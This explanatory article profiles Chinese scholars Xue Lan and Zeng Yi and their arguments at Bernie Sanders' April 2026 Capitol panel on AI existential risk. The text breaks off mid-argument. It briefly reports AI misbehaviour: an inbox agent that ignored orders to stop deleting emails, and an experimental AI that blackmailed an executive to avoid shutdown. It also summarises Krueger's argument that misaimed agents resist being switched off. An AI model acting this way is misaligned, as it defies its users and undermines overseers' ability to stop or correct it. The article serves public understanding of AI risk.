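# Xue Lan and Zeng Yi at Bernie Sanders' April 2026 panel on AI risk

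## What was the Capitol Hill panel, and how did the two Chinese scholars take part?

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent US senator from Vermont, chaired a public discussion in the US Capitol on whether artificial intelligence threatens human survival. Four academics answered his questions. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, joined him in person. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), took part by video from China. Both belong to the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, which advises China's Ministry of Science and Technology, and Xue chairs it. Their family names are Xue and Zeng, but English sources often write their names as Lan Xue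 and Yi Zeng.

Most of Washington treats AI as a contest with China, so it was unusual for a senator to invite two advisers to the Chinese government to speak on a panel at the Capitol. The invitation made news before the panel began.

### Format, audience and date

The event's official video page, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, is titled *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*. Xue's institute at Tsinghua, the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), gave its own news report a slightly milder title, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). The discussion lasted roughly 75 minutes and was streamed live, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*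 reported that the in-person audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, so it was probably sympathetic. Sanders asked all the questions, no other member of Congress spoke, and nobody on the panel argued that the danger was small.

Sources disagree about the panel's date, mostly because of the time difference. Sanders opened by thanking the Chinese guests for being up at seven in the morning. Beijing is twelve hours ahead of Washington in late April, so the panel began at about 7 p.m. on Wednesday 29 April for the audience in Washington and 7 a.m. on Thursday 30 April for Xue and Zeng. American reports use the 29th. I-AIIG uses the 30th, even though it places the event in Washington.

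Two other published dates for the panel are wrong. The newsletter Pekingnology published the full transcript in May 2026 under the title *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* and dated the event "Last Friday (April 30)", but 30 April was a Thursday. A later piece in the same newsletter, *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, dated the discussion to May.

### Superintelligence, loss of control and existential risk

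The discussion turned on three terms, and the speakers did not always use them in the same way.

Superintelligence is AI that would greatly outperform humans at essentially every mental task. At the panel, Tegmark described it as AI that beats people "by huge margins at every job". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, which called on 11 May for progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence, added that it would be capable of operating "independently beyond our control". That condition is better left out of the definition, because experts disagree about whether people could control such a system.

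Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, though definitions vary a good deal. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI, uses the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control. Inside Privacy's summary of the report lists abilities that could lead to this, including evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites the same report as saying that regaining control could be expensive or even impossible. Krueger used the phrase more loosely. He told the audience that a researcher at Meta had asked an AI agent to tidy an inbox, and that the agent began deleting the emails and continued despite repeated orders to stop. Krueger called this loss of control "in a very low-stakes setting". It is a fair illustration,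 but very different from the situation the international report describes.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe. During the evening, Sanders quoted Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, as giving a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Tegmark put the chance of ending "civilization as we know it" at "a lot higher than 20%" if development continues without regulation. Krueger put the risk above 50% if nobody does anything. These are personal judgments about differently worded outcomes under different assumptions, so averaging them would not be useful.

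### Sanders' opening argument

Sanders spoke for several minutes before the first question, and his speech explains the choice of guests. He cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as predicting a revolution ten times bigger than the industrial revolution and ten times faster. Sanders multiplied the two figures to get a hundredfold impact, which was more rhetoric than measurement. He said four AI companies would spend almost $700 billion on data centers in 2026, equal to the price of the Manhattan Project every three weeks. He briefly covered job losses, young people's mental health, privacy and elections before turning to a danger he thought was worse than all of these. He said the companies were building "a runaway train with no brakes" and that people could lose control of AI if it becomes smarter than they are.

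Sanders supported this by quoting people from inside the field. Besides Hinton, he quoted Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. He also cited two public statements from 2023, each of which involved one of the two speakers in the room. Tegmark had organized an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. Sanders credited Krueger with initiating the other statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed it.

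Sanders then asked what had followed. He said there had been no pause, no treaty like the ones governments made about nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate. He concluded that countries must cooperate to prevent a catastrophe, and said this was why he had brought scientists from the United States and China together.

Sanders had said most of this before, in a Senate floor speech with nearly the same opening and the same warning about superintelligence (available on GovInfo, the US government's publishing service). In April he had also made the wider case in the *Wall Street Journal*, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*. The complaint about the Senate is now somewhat out of date. In September 2026 Curi reported in *Scoop* that Sanders was calling senators of both parties to a briefing on AI's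 dangers. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, gave the date as 16 September and named Hinton and Tegmark among the speakers. The briefing was to be private, unlike the April panel, which anyone could watch online.

### Why he wanted Chinese speakers

The Chinese half of the panel was new in April. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) described Sanders as breaking with both parties' shared approach of treating AI development as a race between the United States and China. Responsible Statecraft considered him the only prominent politician then calling for serious international cooperation on the risk.

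Sanders had a practical reason to address China directly. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a federal ban on building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed broader rules, and the obvious objection was that China would pull ahead in the meantime. Fox News reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the idea "idiocy" for that reason. Krueger told the panel that when he argued for slowing down, the two replies he heard most often were "what about China?" and that nothing could be done. Americans who want to slow AI down therefore need some reason to think China might do the same. Two senior Chinese advisers share their worry, which is at least a start but doesn't prove that Beijing would agree to anything.

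Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others attacked the invitations before the event. *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (Semafor, 2026) quotes Sanders's reply that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, then "leading scientists in America can sit down with leading scientists in China". It also reports his view that competition between the two countries did not rule out cooperation on making AI safe. Trump was due to travel to China in May, and Sanders said on the night of the panel that he was "surprised and delighted" to read that AI safety would be on the agenda.

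### What Sanders asked them

Sanders first introduced Zeng as dean of Beijing-AISI, a member of the national expert committee and a member of the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Board on AI. He then introduced Xue as a distinguished professor at Tsinghua, chair of the same committee and a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. So the audience knew from the start that both men had official and academic roles in China.

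The questions that reached the two of them came in this order:

1. To the whole panel: is AI, developing fast and without control, a serious danger to humanity, or are people like Hinton and Yao exaggerating? Zeng answered after Tegmark, and Sanders then asked him to confirm a short summary of his answer.
2. To Xue: the world has come together to prevent nuclear war and to fight pandemics; has it done so effectively for AI?
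3. To Krueger and Zeng: how could AI become independent of human control?
4. To the panel: is it fair to say that even leading experts do not fully understand how AI works, and does anybody know what it will be like in ten or twenty years? Zeng spoke after Krueger and Tegmark.
5. To Zeng: what did he mean by saying that a future superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants, and that the biggest obstacle to living together lies in the humans?
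6. To Xue: what is China doing today to regulate the risks of AI?
7. To Xue: does China worry about what social media, screen time and AI do to children, and what is it doing about it?
8. To "anybody in China": what does history teach about how countries can get together to deal with an existential crisis? Zeng took the question, and Xue then asked to add something.

Zeng spoke mostly about the dangers of AI, including why it might escape control, how little anyone understands it, and how a superintelligence might regard humans. Xue spoke mostly about Chinese and international policy. This division came largely from Sanders, who decided what to ask each of them. Zeng also discussed policy in his last turn, when he returned to the question about children and described a new Chinese regulation.

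Sanders addressed his first question, about extinction, to the panelists in general. When he came to Xue, he asked about international cooperation instead, and he never returned to extinction. Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panelists agreed that warnings such as Hinton's were not overstated, but the transcript supports this only for the other three. Xue spoke of AI risks and the need for guardrails, but he gave no view that evening on how likely AI is to destroy humanity, because nobody pressed him for one. The transcript therefore doesn't show whether he agreed with the warnings or doubted them.

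Xue almost didn't get to make his best-known remarks of the night, which were about the idea of an AI race and where the two countries might cooperate. Sanders had begun to hand the eighth question to Krueger and Tegmark when Zeng broke in to say that Xue would like to add to the answer. A little later, Sanders asked Krueger "or anybody else" what stood in the way of bringing China, the United States and other countries together. Krueger and Tegmark, who were in the room, answered, and Xue and Zeng, who were in China, did not speak again.

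### The records

Sanders' official recording, *LIVE: The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, is the primary record. Its automatic captions are useful for finding passages but unreliable for names, rendering Brookings as "Brooklyn Brookens". Pekingnology's transcript covers the whole event, with the spoken English lightly edited. On 13 May, Xue's institute published its own text of his exchanges with Sanders in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). This version is more polished than what he said at the event, omits the exchange about children, and includes a question from Sanders that appears in neither the captions nor the transcript.

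Quotations from the panel follow the transcript, checked against the video's captions where the wording matters. News reports are less reliable about who said what. Broadband Breakfast's otherwise useful account credits Sanders with a polling figure that Tegmark cited, and says Xue briefed the UN Security Council on AI, when it was Zeng who mentioned giving such a briefing.

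## Who are Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, and whom do they advise?

Xue Lan is a scholar of public policy, and Zeng Yi is an AI researcher. Both advise Chinese officials, but neither makes Chinese policy. They have decision-making power only at the institutes they run and, in Xue's case, on the boards of two technology companies.

| Main post | Holder | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor of the State Council | Xue | Advising China's cabinet |
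| National expert committee | Xue (chair), Zeng | Advising the science ministry on how to govern AI |
| AI Strategic Advisory Committee (2017) | Xue | Advising the same ministry on how to develop AI |
| Dean of Schwarzman College and of I-AIIG | Xue | Running a college and a research institute at Tsinghua |
| Independent director of SenseTime and Lenovo | Xue | Voting on company decisions |
| Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng | Leading research |
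| Dean of Beijing-AISI | Zeng | Running a research institute |

### Xue Lan

Xue came to AI through the study of government. The Org's career profile, *Xue Lan*, begins with a 1982 optics degree in Changchun, China. He then went to the United States, where he earned a master's degree at Stony Brook in 1987 and a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991. After working as an assistant professor at George Washington University, he returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua. Between 2000 and 2018 he rose from associate dean to dean of its School of Public Policy and Management, according to his University of Hong Kong biography.

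Xue Lan studies science and technology policy, crisis management and global governance, so the Broadband Breakfast headline that called the panel's guests "computer scientists" doesn't fit him. He told Sanders that he had studied science and technology policy "for a lifetime". That gives him some authority on how governments handle a risky technology, but he has to rely on other people's research about whether AI might escape human control.

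Xue is now dean of both Schwarzman College and I-AIIG at Tsinghua. About 80% of the students in Schwarzman College's master's program come from outside China. I-AIIG recommends AI policy for China, analyzes what other countries are doing, and holds international conferences that cover topics including the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A recent forum in Shanghai, in July 2026, drew more than 300 people from governments, UN agencies, universities and companies, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026).

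His highest government title is Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. Counsellors give advice but have no vote in the cabinet. Still, Singer and colleagues consider him an important outside adviser to the council, and they note that academics are one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach China's leaders. How often the leaders take Xue's advice is not public.

Xue began advising the Ministry of Science and Technology before he became chair of its expert committee. In November 2017 the ministry formed an AI Strategic Advisory Committee to advise on "major deployments" in developing AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, profiled the committee's 27 members. Seventeen belonged to China's two national academies of science and engineering, five came from industry, and Xue was one of the few remaining academics. CSET found Chinese reports of only two events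 that the whole committee attended, in November 2017 and February 2019, so members may not have had much regular influence through it.

Xue's Brookings fellowship, which Sanders mentioned, is non-resident, so he is affiliated with Brookings but works elsewhere. He is also an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon. He has served on the United Nations' Committee of Experts on Public Administration and on the Leadership Panel of its Internet Governance Forum, according to the Forum's *Mr. Lan Xue*. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026) also lists a seat on a science and technology advisory board of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These posts, also advisory, have made Xue a familiar figure abroad. A month before the panel, he spoke at a UN consultation on AI governance, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026).

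Sanders left out Xue's company directorships, and company filings confirm two of them. SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025*, which the Chinese AI company filed two days before the panel, lists Xue as an independent non-executive director, a board member with no management job. He chairs its nomination and corporate governance committees and sits on the committee that sets executives' pay. SenseTime's website still listed him as a director in July 2026. *SenseTime Group Inc*, a page in Webb-site's database of Hong Kong companies, puts his fees for 2024 at 1.278 million yuan, or about $175,000. Xue is also an independent non-executive director of Lenovo, which makes computers and AI servers, and Lenovo's *FY2026/27 First Quarter Results Announcement* (2026) shows that he still held that position on 13 August. A profile on The Org also lists a directorship at Neusoft, a company listed in Shanghai,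 but the profile is the only source for it.

These seats matter because Xue advises the government on rules that affect both companies. On the panel, Zeng said that scientists should speak "from the perspective of science, not from the perspective of benefit", and added that all four guests came from "science and science policy". That was true of their main jobs, but it would have helped the audience to know that Xue was also a paid director of an AI company. A SenseTime director has little to gain from warning people about AI but more to gain from light regulation, so Xue's praise for China's "balanced" approach needs more independent support than his warnings do.

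### Zeng Yi

Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he studies brain-inspired AI, which borrows its designs from what scientists know about biological brains. He also works on the ethics, governance and safety of AI, and he founded the Center for Long-term AI. On the panel he insisted that today's AI is "only an information processing system" with no real understanding. Many researchers would dispute that, but it is a natural view for someone who wants to build AI that works more like a brain.

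In May 2019 Zeng led the team that wrote the Beijing AI Principles. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research center, released them to guide the research, use, governance and "long-term planning" of AI. According to New America's *Translation* (2019), a Chinese industry alliance published a draft pledge on self-discipline three days after the Beijing principles, and on 17 June the national expert committee, which included Zeng, published its own principles. In CGTN's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019), Zeng said that many companies were developing "human-centric approaches", but that China wanted to promote "the harmony between the human and ecology". He made a similar point to Sanders seven years later, saying that humans, AI and other living things should form a "symbiotic society".

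Zeng was one of the experts who briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023. He said that AI models could not be trusted as responsible agents to help people make decisions. He also warned of a risk of human extinction from AI in both the near and the long term, and said of the long term that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humans". He said that humans must always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons, and that the UN should produce an international framework for governing AI. On the April 2026 panel, he referred to this briefing and repeated the point about nuclear weapons.

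Sanders called Zeng a member of the UN's High-Level Advisory Board on AI. The group was actually called the High-level Advisory Body, and the description was out of date. Secretary-General António Guterres announced the body in October 2023, and it finished its work with a final report in September 2024. By June 2025, Singer and colleagues were writing that Zeng "served" on it. Sanders' staff may have relied on Zeng's own list of posts, BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, which gives no end date for the membership. The UN has since created a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI, whose members took their seats in February 2026. Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2026) identified Song Haitao, an AI expert from Shanghai, as one of them.

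According to the same list, Zeng has advised UNESCO on AI ethics since 2020 and the World Health Organization on AI in health since 2019. He has co-chaired the AI committee of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference since 2024. He also sat on the expert advisory panel for the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025.

Zeng's institute, Beijing-AISI, opened in September 2024, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) from DigiChina, a Stanford University project that studies Chinese technology policy. AISI stands for "AI safety institute", the name Britain and the United States gave in November 2023 to the government bodies they set up to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Singer and colleagues describe Beijing-AISI as working like such an institute for the city of Beijing, and believe it carries out safety tests on Chinese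 models. Zeng mentioned one of its projects, a benchmark for AI threats, on the panel.

Despite its name, the institute is not China's national safety institute. It is unclear who funds it. Singer and colleagues liken its role to that of a city body but name no funder. A profile on a Beijing Normal University website lists several aims besides research, including sharing Beijing's experience with other provinces and amplifying "China's voice" in the world. That last aim is fairly common for a national research body, but it means Zeng's institute has a role in Chinese diplomacy as well as in science.

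### The national expert committee

Xue and Zeng's oldest formal tie is the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee. According to Xue, the Ministry of Science and Technology set it up in March 2019 to research policy recommendations and to find areas for international cooperation. Two years earlier the State Council had published a national plan for developing AI, which the ministry led. New America lists the committee's seven original members:

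- Xue Lan, Tsinghua University (chair)
- Li Renhan, Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun, Peking University
- Gao Qiqi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen, JD.com, an online retailer
- Yin Qi, Megvii, a company known for face recognition

The committee had five academics, two people from industry and no serving minister. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist from outside the committee, reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting.

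The committee is known for two documents. The first is its June 2019 list of eight principles for "responsible AI", including "agile governance", an idea Xue explained to Sanders. The second is a set of ethical norms from September 2021, with six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones. Under the norms, which go further on control, people should have the right to shut down an AI system at any time, and developers and users should "ensure that AI is always under human control". Singer and colleagues think this was when worries about catastrophic AI risk, until then mostly a matter for technical experts, first entered Chinese policy in a significant way.

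Neither document is a law, so the committee has to persuade people to follow them. Georgetown's CSET noted in the introduction to its translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), that the committee did not specify how anyone would enforce the norms, or any punishment for breaking them. In Yicai Global's *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*, an interview published a year after the first document, Xue said that more AI companies had adopted internal policies based on the principles, but that companies needed to do more, especially about users' privacy. As chairman, Xue was judging his own committee's work, so his statement is weak evidence that the principles changed what companies did.

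Members of the expert committee can suggest what binding rules should contain, but other bodies issue them. On 3 April 2026, less than four weeks before the panel, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued measures on the ethical review of AI research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026).

It is hard to tell how active the committee is today. Fudan University's profile from July 2026 still lists Xue as the committee's director, and Sanders introduced both men as current members. But Singer and colleagues, writing in 2025, said that Xue "was" the chair, while describing Zeng's seat in the present tense. On the panel, Xue said that he and Zeng had "worked together" on the committee, but he mentioned it only in connection with its early principles. The committee probably still exists, but its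 best-known work is at least five years old, and the two men's other connections are likely to matter more to their influence in 2026.

### CnAISDA, China's answer to the AI safety institutes

One of those connections is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which both men helped create. It presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes.

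At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Tegmark commented on AI safety, and several Chinese speakers responded with enthusiasm for a Chinese safety institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. In a UN speech in September, he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. By then several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's institute, according to Singer and colleagues. In November 2024, the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes. None of the ten founding members was Chinese, although some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting.

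CnAISDA finally appeared in February 2025, with a launch event in Paris on the 11th, during an international AI summit. Its name in Chinese was the one on Zeng's slide, but its center was Tsinghua. Xue's institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute organized the launch, as Tsinghua I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) reported, and Xue was among the speakers. DigiChina found that CnAISDA gave Tsinghua as its main contact and listed eight member institutions:

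- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng is a professor
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry

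Beijing-AISI was not on the list, but Singer and colleagues name Zeng, along with Xue, Andrew Yao and the former diplomat Fu Ying, among the notable figures who helped build the association. Zeng seems to have promoted the idea early, before Tsinghua, which had stronger connections in government and abroad, took the lead.

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international discussions of AI safety, and it also advises the government. In its launch document, it called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". That is strong language for a state-backed body, especially as France and India had just announced their own institutes without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control.

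In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, researchers or budget, whereas the British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although some of its members did. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an earlier survey by two of the same researchers, had found that most of those members were already doing this kind of work before the association existed. The association gave them a common name and a point of contact for foreigners.

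The English name puts "safety" before "development", and the Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suspect this is deliberate, meant to emphasize safety to audiences abroad and development to those at home.

CnAISDA's relationship with the Chinese government is unclear. Fu Ying wrote that it was "established with government support", and Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish which part of the government gave the support. They suggest it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. DigiChina saw no clear indication that CnAISDA was a formal government office, though it noted that some members answer to ministries and that the state supervises all of them. An American official who talks to CnAISDA is therefore talking to people whom Beijing evidently allows to represent China but who can't commit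 it to anything.

It has taken on a little more since then. In July 2025 Chinese AI companies renewed voluntary safety commitments under its name, though DeepSeek, one of the best-known developers, did not take part, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. In July 2026 more than 70 people attended a CnAISDA workshop in Shanghai, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States and India. Tsinghua I-AIIG reported afterwards that the association would continue researching how to test frontier AI for safety and would promote safety standards. This is closer to what the British institute does, but a workshop and a plan still fall far short of a testing program.

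### How they came to speak about extreme risk

Singer and colleagues trace Chinese concern about catastrophic AI risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. That concern became much more visible in 2023, when Chinese experts began to sign joint warnings with Western ones. Xue and Zeng have both signed such warnings, but mostly different ones.

Zeng signed the one-sentence May 2023 statement on extinction that Sanders quoted at the panel. Singer and colleagues do not mention Xue as a signatory, but they connect him with the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts that Yao helps to convene. The first public statement from these meetings, in October 2023, called for coordinated action to stop "uncontrolled frontier AI development from posing unacceptable risks to humanity". Xue had signed two of the three statements issued by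 June 2025. Singer and colleagues do not list Zeng as a signatory of any of the three, though their short profile of him may be incomplete.

Xue also co-wrote "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress", published in *Science* in May 2024, with Bengio as lead author and with Yao and others. Singer and colleagues do not list Zeng as an author. The article warned that AI was advancing quickly towards systems that could enable large-scale misuse, or even cause "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous ...". In the same year Xue led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good, meaning that every country benefits from it, whoever pays.

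This record helps clarify whether Xue shares the other guests' fear of extinction, which the panel left open. He had already put his name to an article about permanently losing control of AI, so his silence on the matter that evening is poor evidence that he thought the danger was exaggerated. It is still unclear how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, because a joint article shows only what all its authors were willing to sign, and Xue, as a policy scholar, presumably contributed more on governance than on the technical forecasts. Zeng's position is clearer because he had himself warned the Security Council of extinction.

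Xue and Zeng both signed a later statement, from 2025, which called for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Tegmark also signed it, and Zeng mentioned this in his first answer to Sanders. So three of the four guests had already agreed in writing on the evening's main subject.

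## What did they tell the audience about the dangers of AI?

Over several answers, Zeng argued that nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligence safe, that people already trust today's AI too much, and that they will lose control if they hand their decisions to it. He added that mathematics rules out a perfectly safe AI, and that AI's vices are copied from human ones, so people should become kinder and build an AI that cares about others. The first three claims are fairly strong. The mathematical claim, as he put it, is mostly mistaken. His hopeful conclusion depends on the claim that AI's vices come from humans, which his own institute's research does not support.

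### A prohibition with conditions

In his first answer, Zeng sided with Hinton and cited the 2025 statement on superintelligence that he, Xue and Tegmark had signed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark leads, launched it on 22 October, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Its signatories include Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, who leads another AI institute at Tsinghua, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*.

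On the panel, Zeng shortened all this to "we should stop superintelligence", which leaves out the conditions. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the text "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That understates a text that uses the word "prohibition", but Russell is right that the signatories did not rule out superintelligence permanently. Zeng doesn't rule it out either. In a February interview, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he said it was better to "slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety first.

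The institute also published a poll. According to Hardin, it found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark told the panel that 95% of Americans oppose an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everybody outside the 5%, though not all of them necessarily oppose such a race.

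Zeng justified the prohibition by saying that there is no "scientific evidence" that a superintelligence can be kept from causing a catastrophe, and no practical way to do it. Nobody on the panel disputed this. Krueger said he had recently asked a workshop full of researchers whether any of them thought they could reliably tell if an AI might turn against people, and nobody raised a hand. The researchers work on this problem and would have good reason to announce a solution.

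The lack of evidence doesn't show that a safe superintelligence is impossible, but Zeng argues that whoever wants to build one should first show that it will be safe. The usual reply is that engineers make machines safe by building them and fixing what goes wrong, as they did with aircraft. That works only if people survive the early failures and can still fix things afterwards, which Zeng, Krueger and Tegmark all doubt.

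Zeng has another reason for doubt, which he didn't explain to Sanders. In the China Daily interview, he described superintelligence as "a life-like entity" that would develop its own consciousness, and he saw this as one reason it would be hard to control. The 2025 statement defines superintelligence only by its performance on mental tasks. A system that pursues the wrong goal with great skill is dangerous whether or not it is conscious, so Zeng's case is stronger without this assumption.

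### How much today's AI understands

Zeng told Sanders that AI could cause a catastrophe before superintelligence exists. He said companies want the public to believe that current AI really understands things, and sometimes that it is conscious or has emotions. When he once told a journalist that AI has no emotions, the journalist replied, "I just don't believe you". Zeng argued that people who misjudge an "information processing system" this way will rely on it and then get hurt in ways they could not foresee. He had made the same argument in his Security Council briefing (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023).

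Zeng claims that people trust AI too readily and that AI understands nothing. The first claim is easy to accept, but the second is an old dispute. In his slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng questions Alan Turing's view that a machine which behaves intelligently is intelligent. Those who side with Turing can point to what the systems do. Krueger told the panel that for a dozen years he had heard people name things AI would never manage. Half the time, he said, AI managed them within a year, and the other half it could already do them. There is also some evidence from inside the systems. In a 2023 paper, Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro reported progress in finding out how language models represent knowledge, including circuits that recur from one model to another.

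None of this proves that a language model knows what love is, to take Zeng's example. But if "real understanding" makes no difference to what a system can do, then lacking it doesn't make the system safer or help anyone predict where it will fail. If it does make a difference, Zeng should be able to name the tasks that today's AI can't perform, and AI has gone on to perform many of the tasks on earlier lists of this kind. A listener who accepts that AI understands nothing may also well conclude that there is little to fear from it, which is the opposite of what Zeng wants. He could make his point about unforeseen harm without any theory of understanding, because nobody can yet explain in detail why these systems behave as they do. Tegmark made that argument a few minutes later, when he said that engineers do not program the most powerful systems but "grow them" from data and computing power.

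### Handing over decisions

When Sanders asked how AI could become independent of human control, Zeng answered that people might give AI the power to decide, or might be unable to tell "whether, when, and how" to step in. He said that with older AI and the first language models, a person looked at the output and chose what to do with it. Newer systems work too fast for anyone to spot a danger in time, and their behavior is hard to interpret. Zeng later applied this argument to nuclear weapons.

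People can do something about both problems. They can keep important decisions for themselves and limit a system to a speed they can follow. But a firm that makes its AI wait for approval is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, and Tegmark warned that companies and countries will hand more and more decisions to machines in order to compete.

Zeng said little about what the AI itself might do, and Krueger's answer was better on this point. Krueger said companies are building agents that act for long periods without supervision, and the main plan for controlling them is to give them the right goals, which nobody knows how to do reliably. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't pursue that goal afterwards. Tegmark credited this argument to Omohundro, who made it almost 20 years ago, and described an experiment that seems to support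 it. An AI learned that it would be shut down at 5 p.m., discovered from company emails that the executive responsible was having an affair, and threatened to tell his wife.

In that experiment, a person had kept the decision and made it, but the AI worked against him. In Krueger's other example, the owner of the runaway inbox agent also knew something was wrong but had no working way to stop it. Zeng's word "how" covers such cases, but Krueger explains why they might become common.

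### What Gödel and Turing proved

Zeng ended that answer with his boldest claim. "Maybe we cannot create a 100% safe AI", he said, and immediately called this "a scientific fact". He drew his evidence from mathematical logic. In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert hoped to base all of mathematics on a single set of formal rules. He wanted the rules to be complete (able to prove or disprove every statement), consistent (never leading to a contradiction) and decidable (a mechanical method could tell whether any given statement follows from them).

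In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of rules of this kind can be complete if it covers ordinary arithmetic. In 1936 Turing proved that the mechanical method does not exist. Zeng told the panel that completeness, decidability and consistency all fail, but he was wrong about consistency. Gödel showed that such rules cannot prove their own consistency, but they may still be consistent.

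Turing's proof matters more for AI, because it is about computer programs. Suppose somebody had a perfect tester, which could predict whether any program will eventually stop or run forever. A programmer could then write a program that runs the tester on itself and does the opposite of what the tester predicts, such as running forever if the prediction is that it will stop. The tester would be wrong about this program, so there can be no perfect tester.

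In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every non-trivial question about what programs do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the proof, which is easy to adapt to safety. For any program, you can write a second one that runs the first in a sealed simulation and, if the simulation finishes, deletes every file on the computer. The second program is dangerous exactly when the first one stops. A perfect safety test for all programs could therefore be used to predict whether any program stops, which Turing showed is impossible.

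So far this supports Zeng. But it rules out only a single test that works for every program, and people can still prove things about particular programs. Here is one that controls a medicine pump:

```
read a whole number n
if n is greater than 10, set n to 10
while n is greater than 0:
    release one unit of medicine
    subtract 1 from n
```

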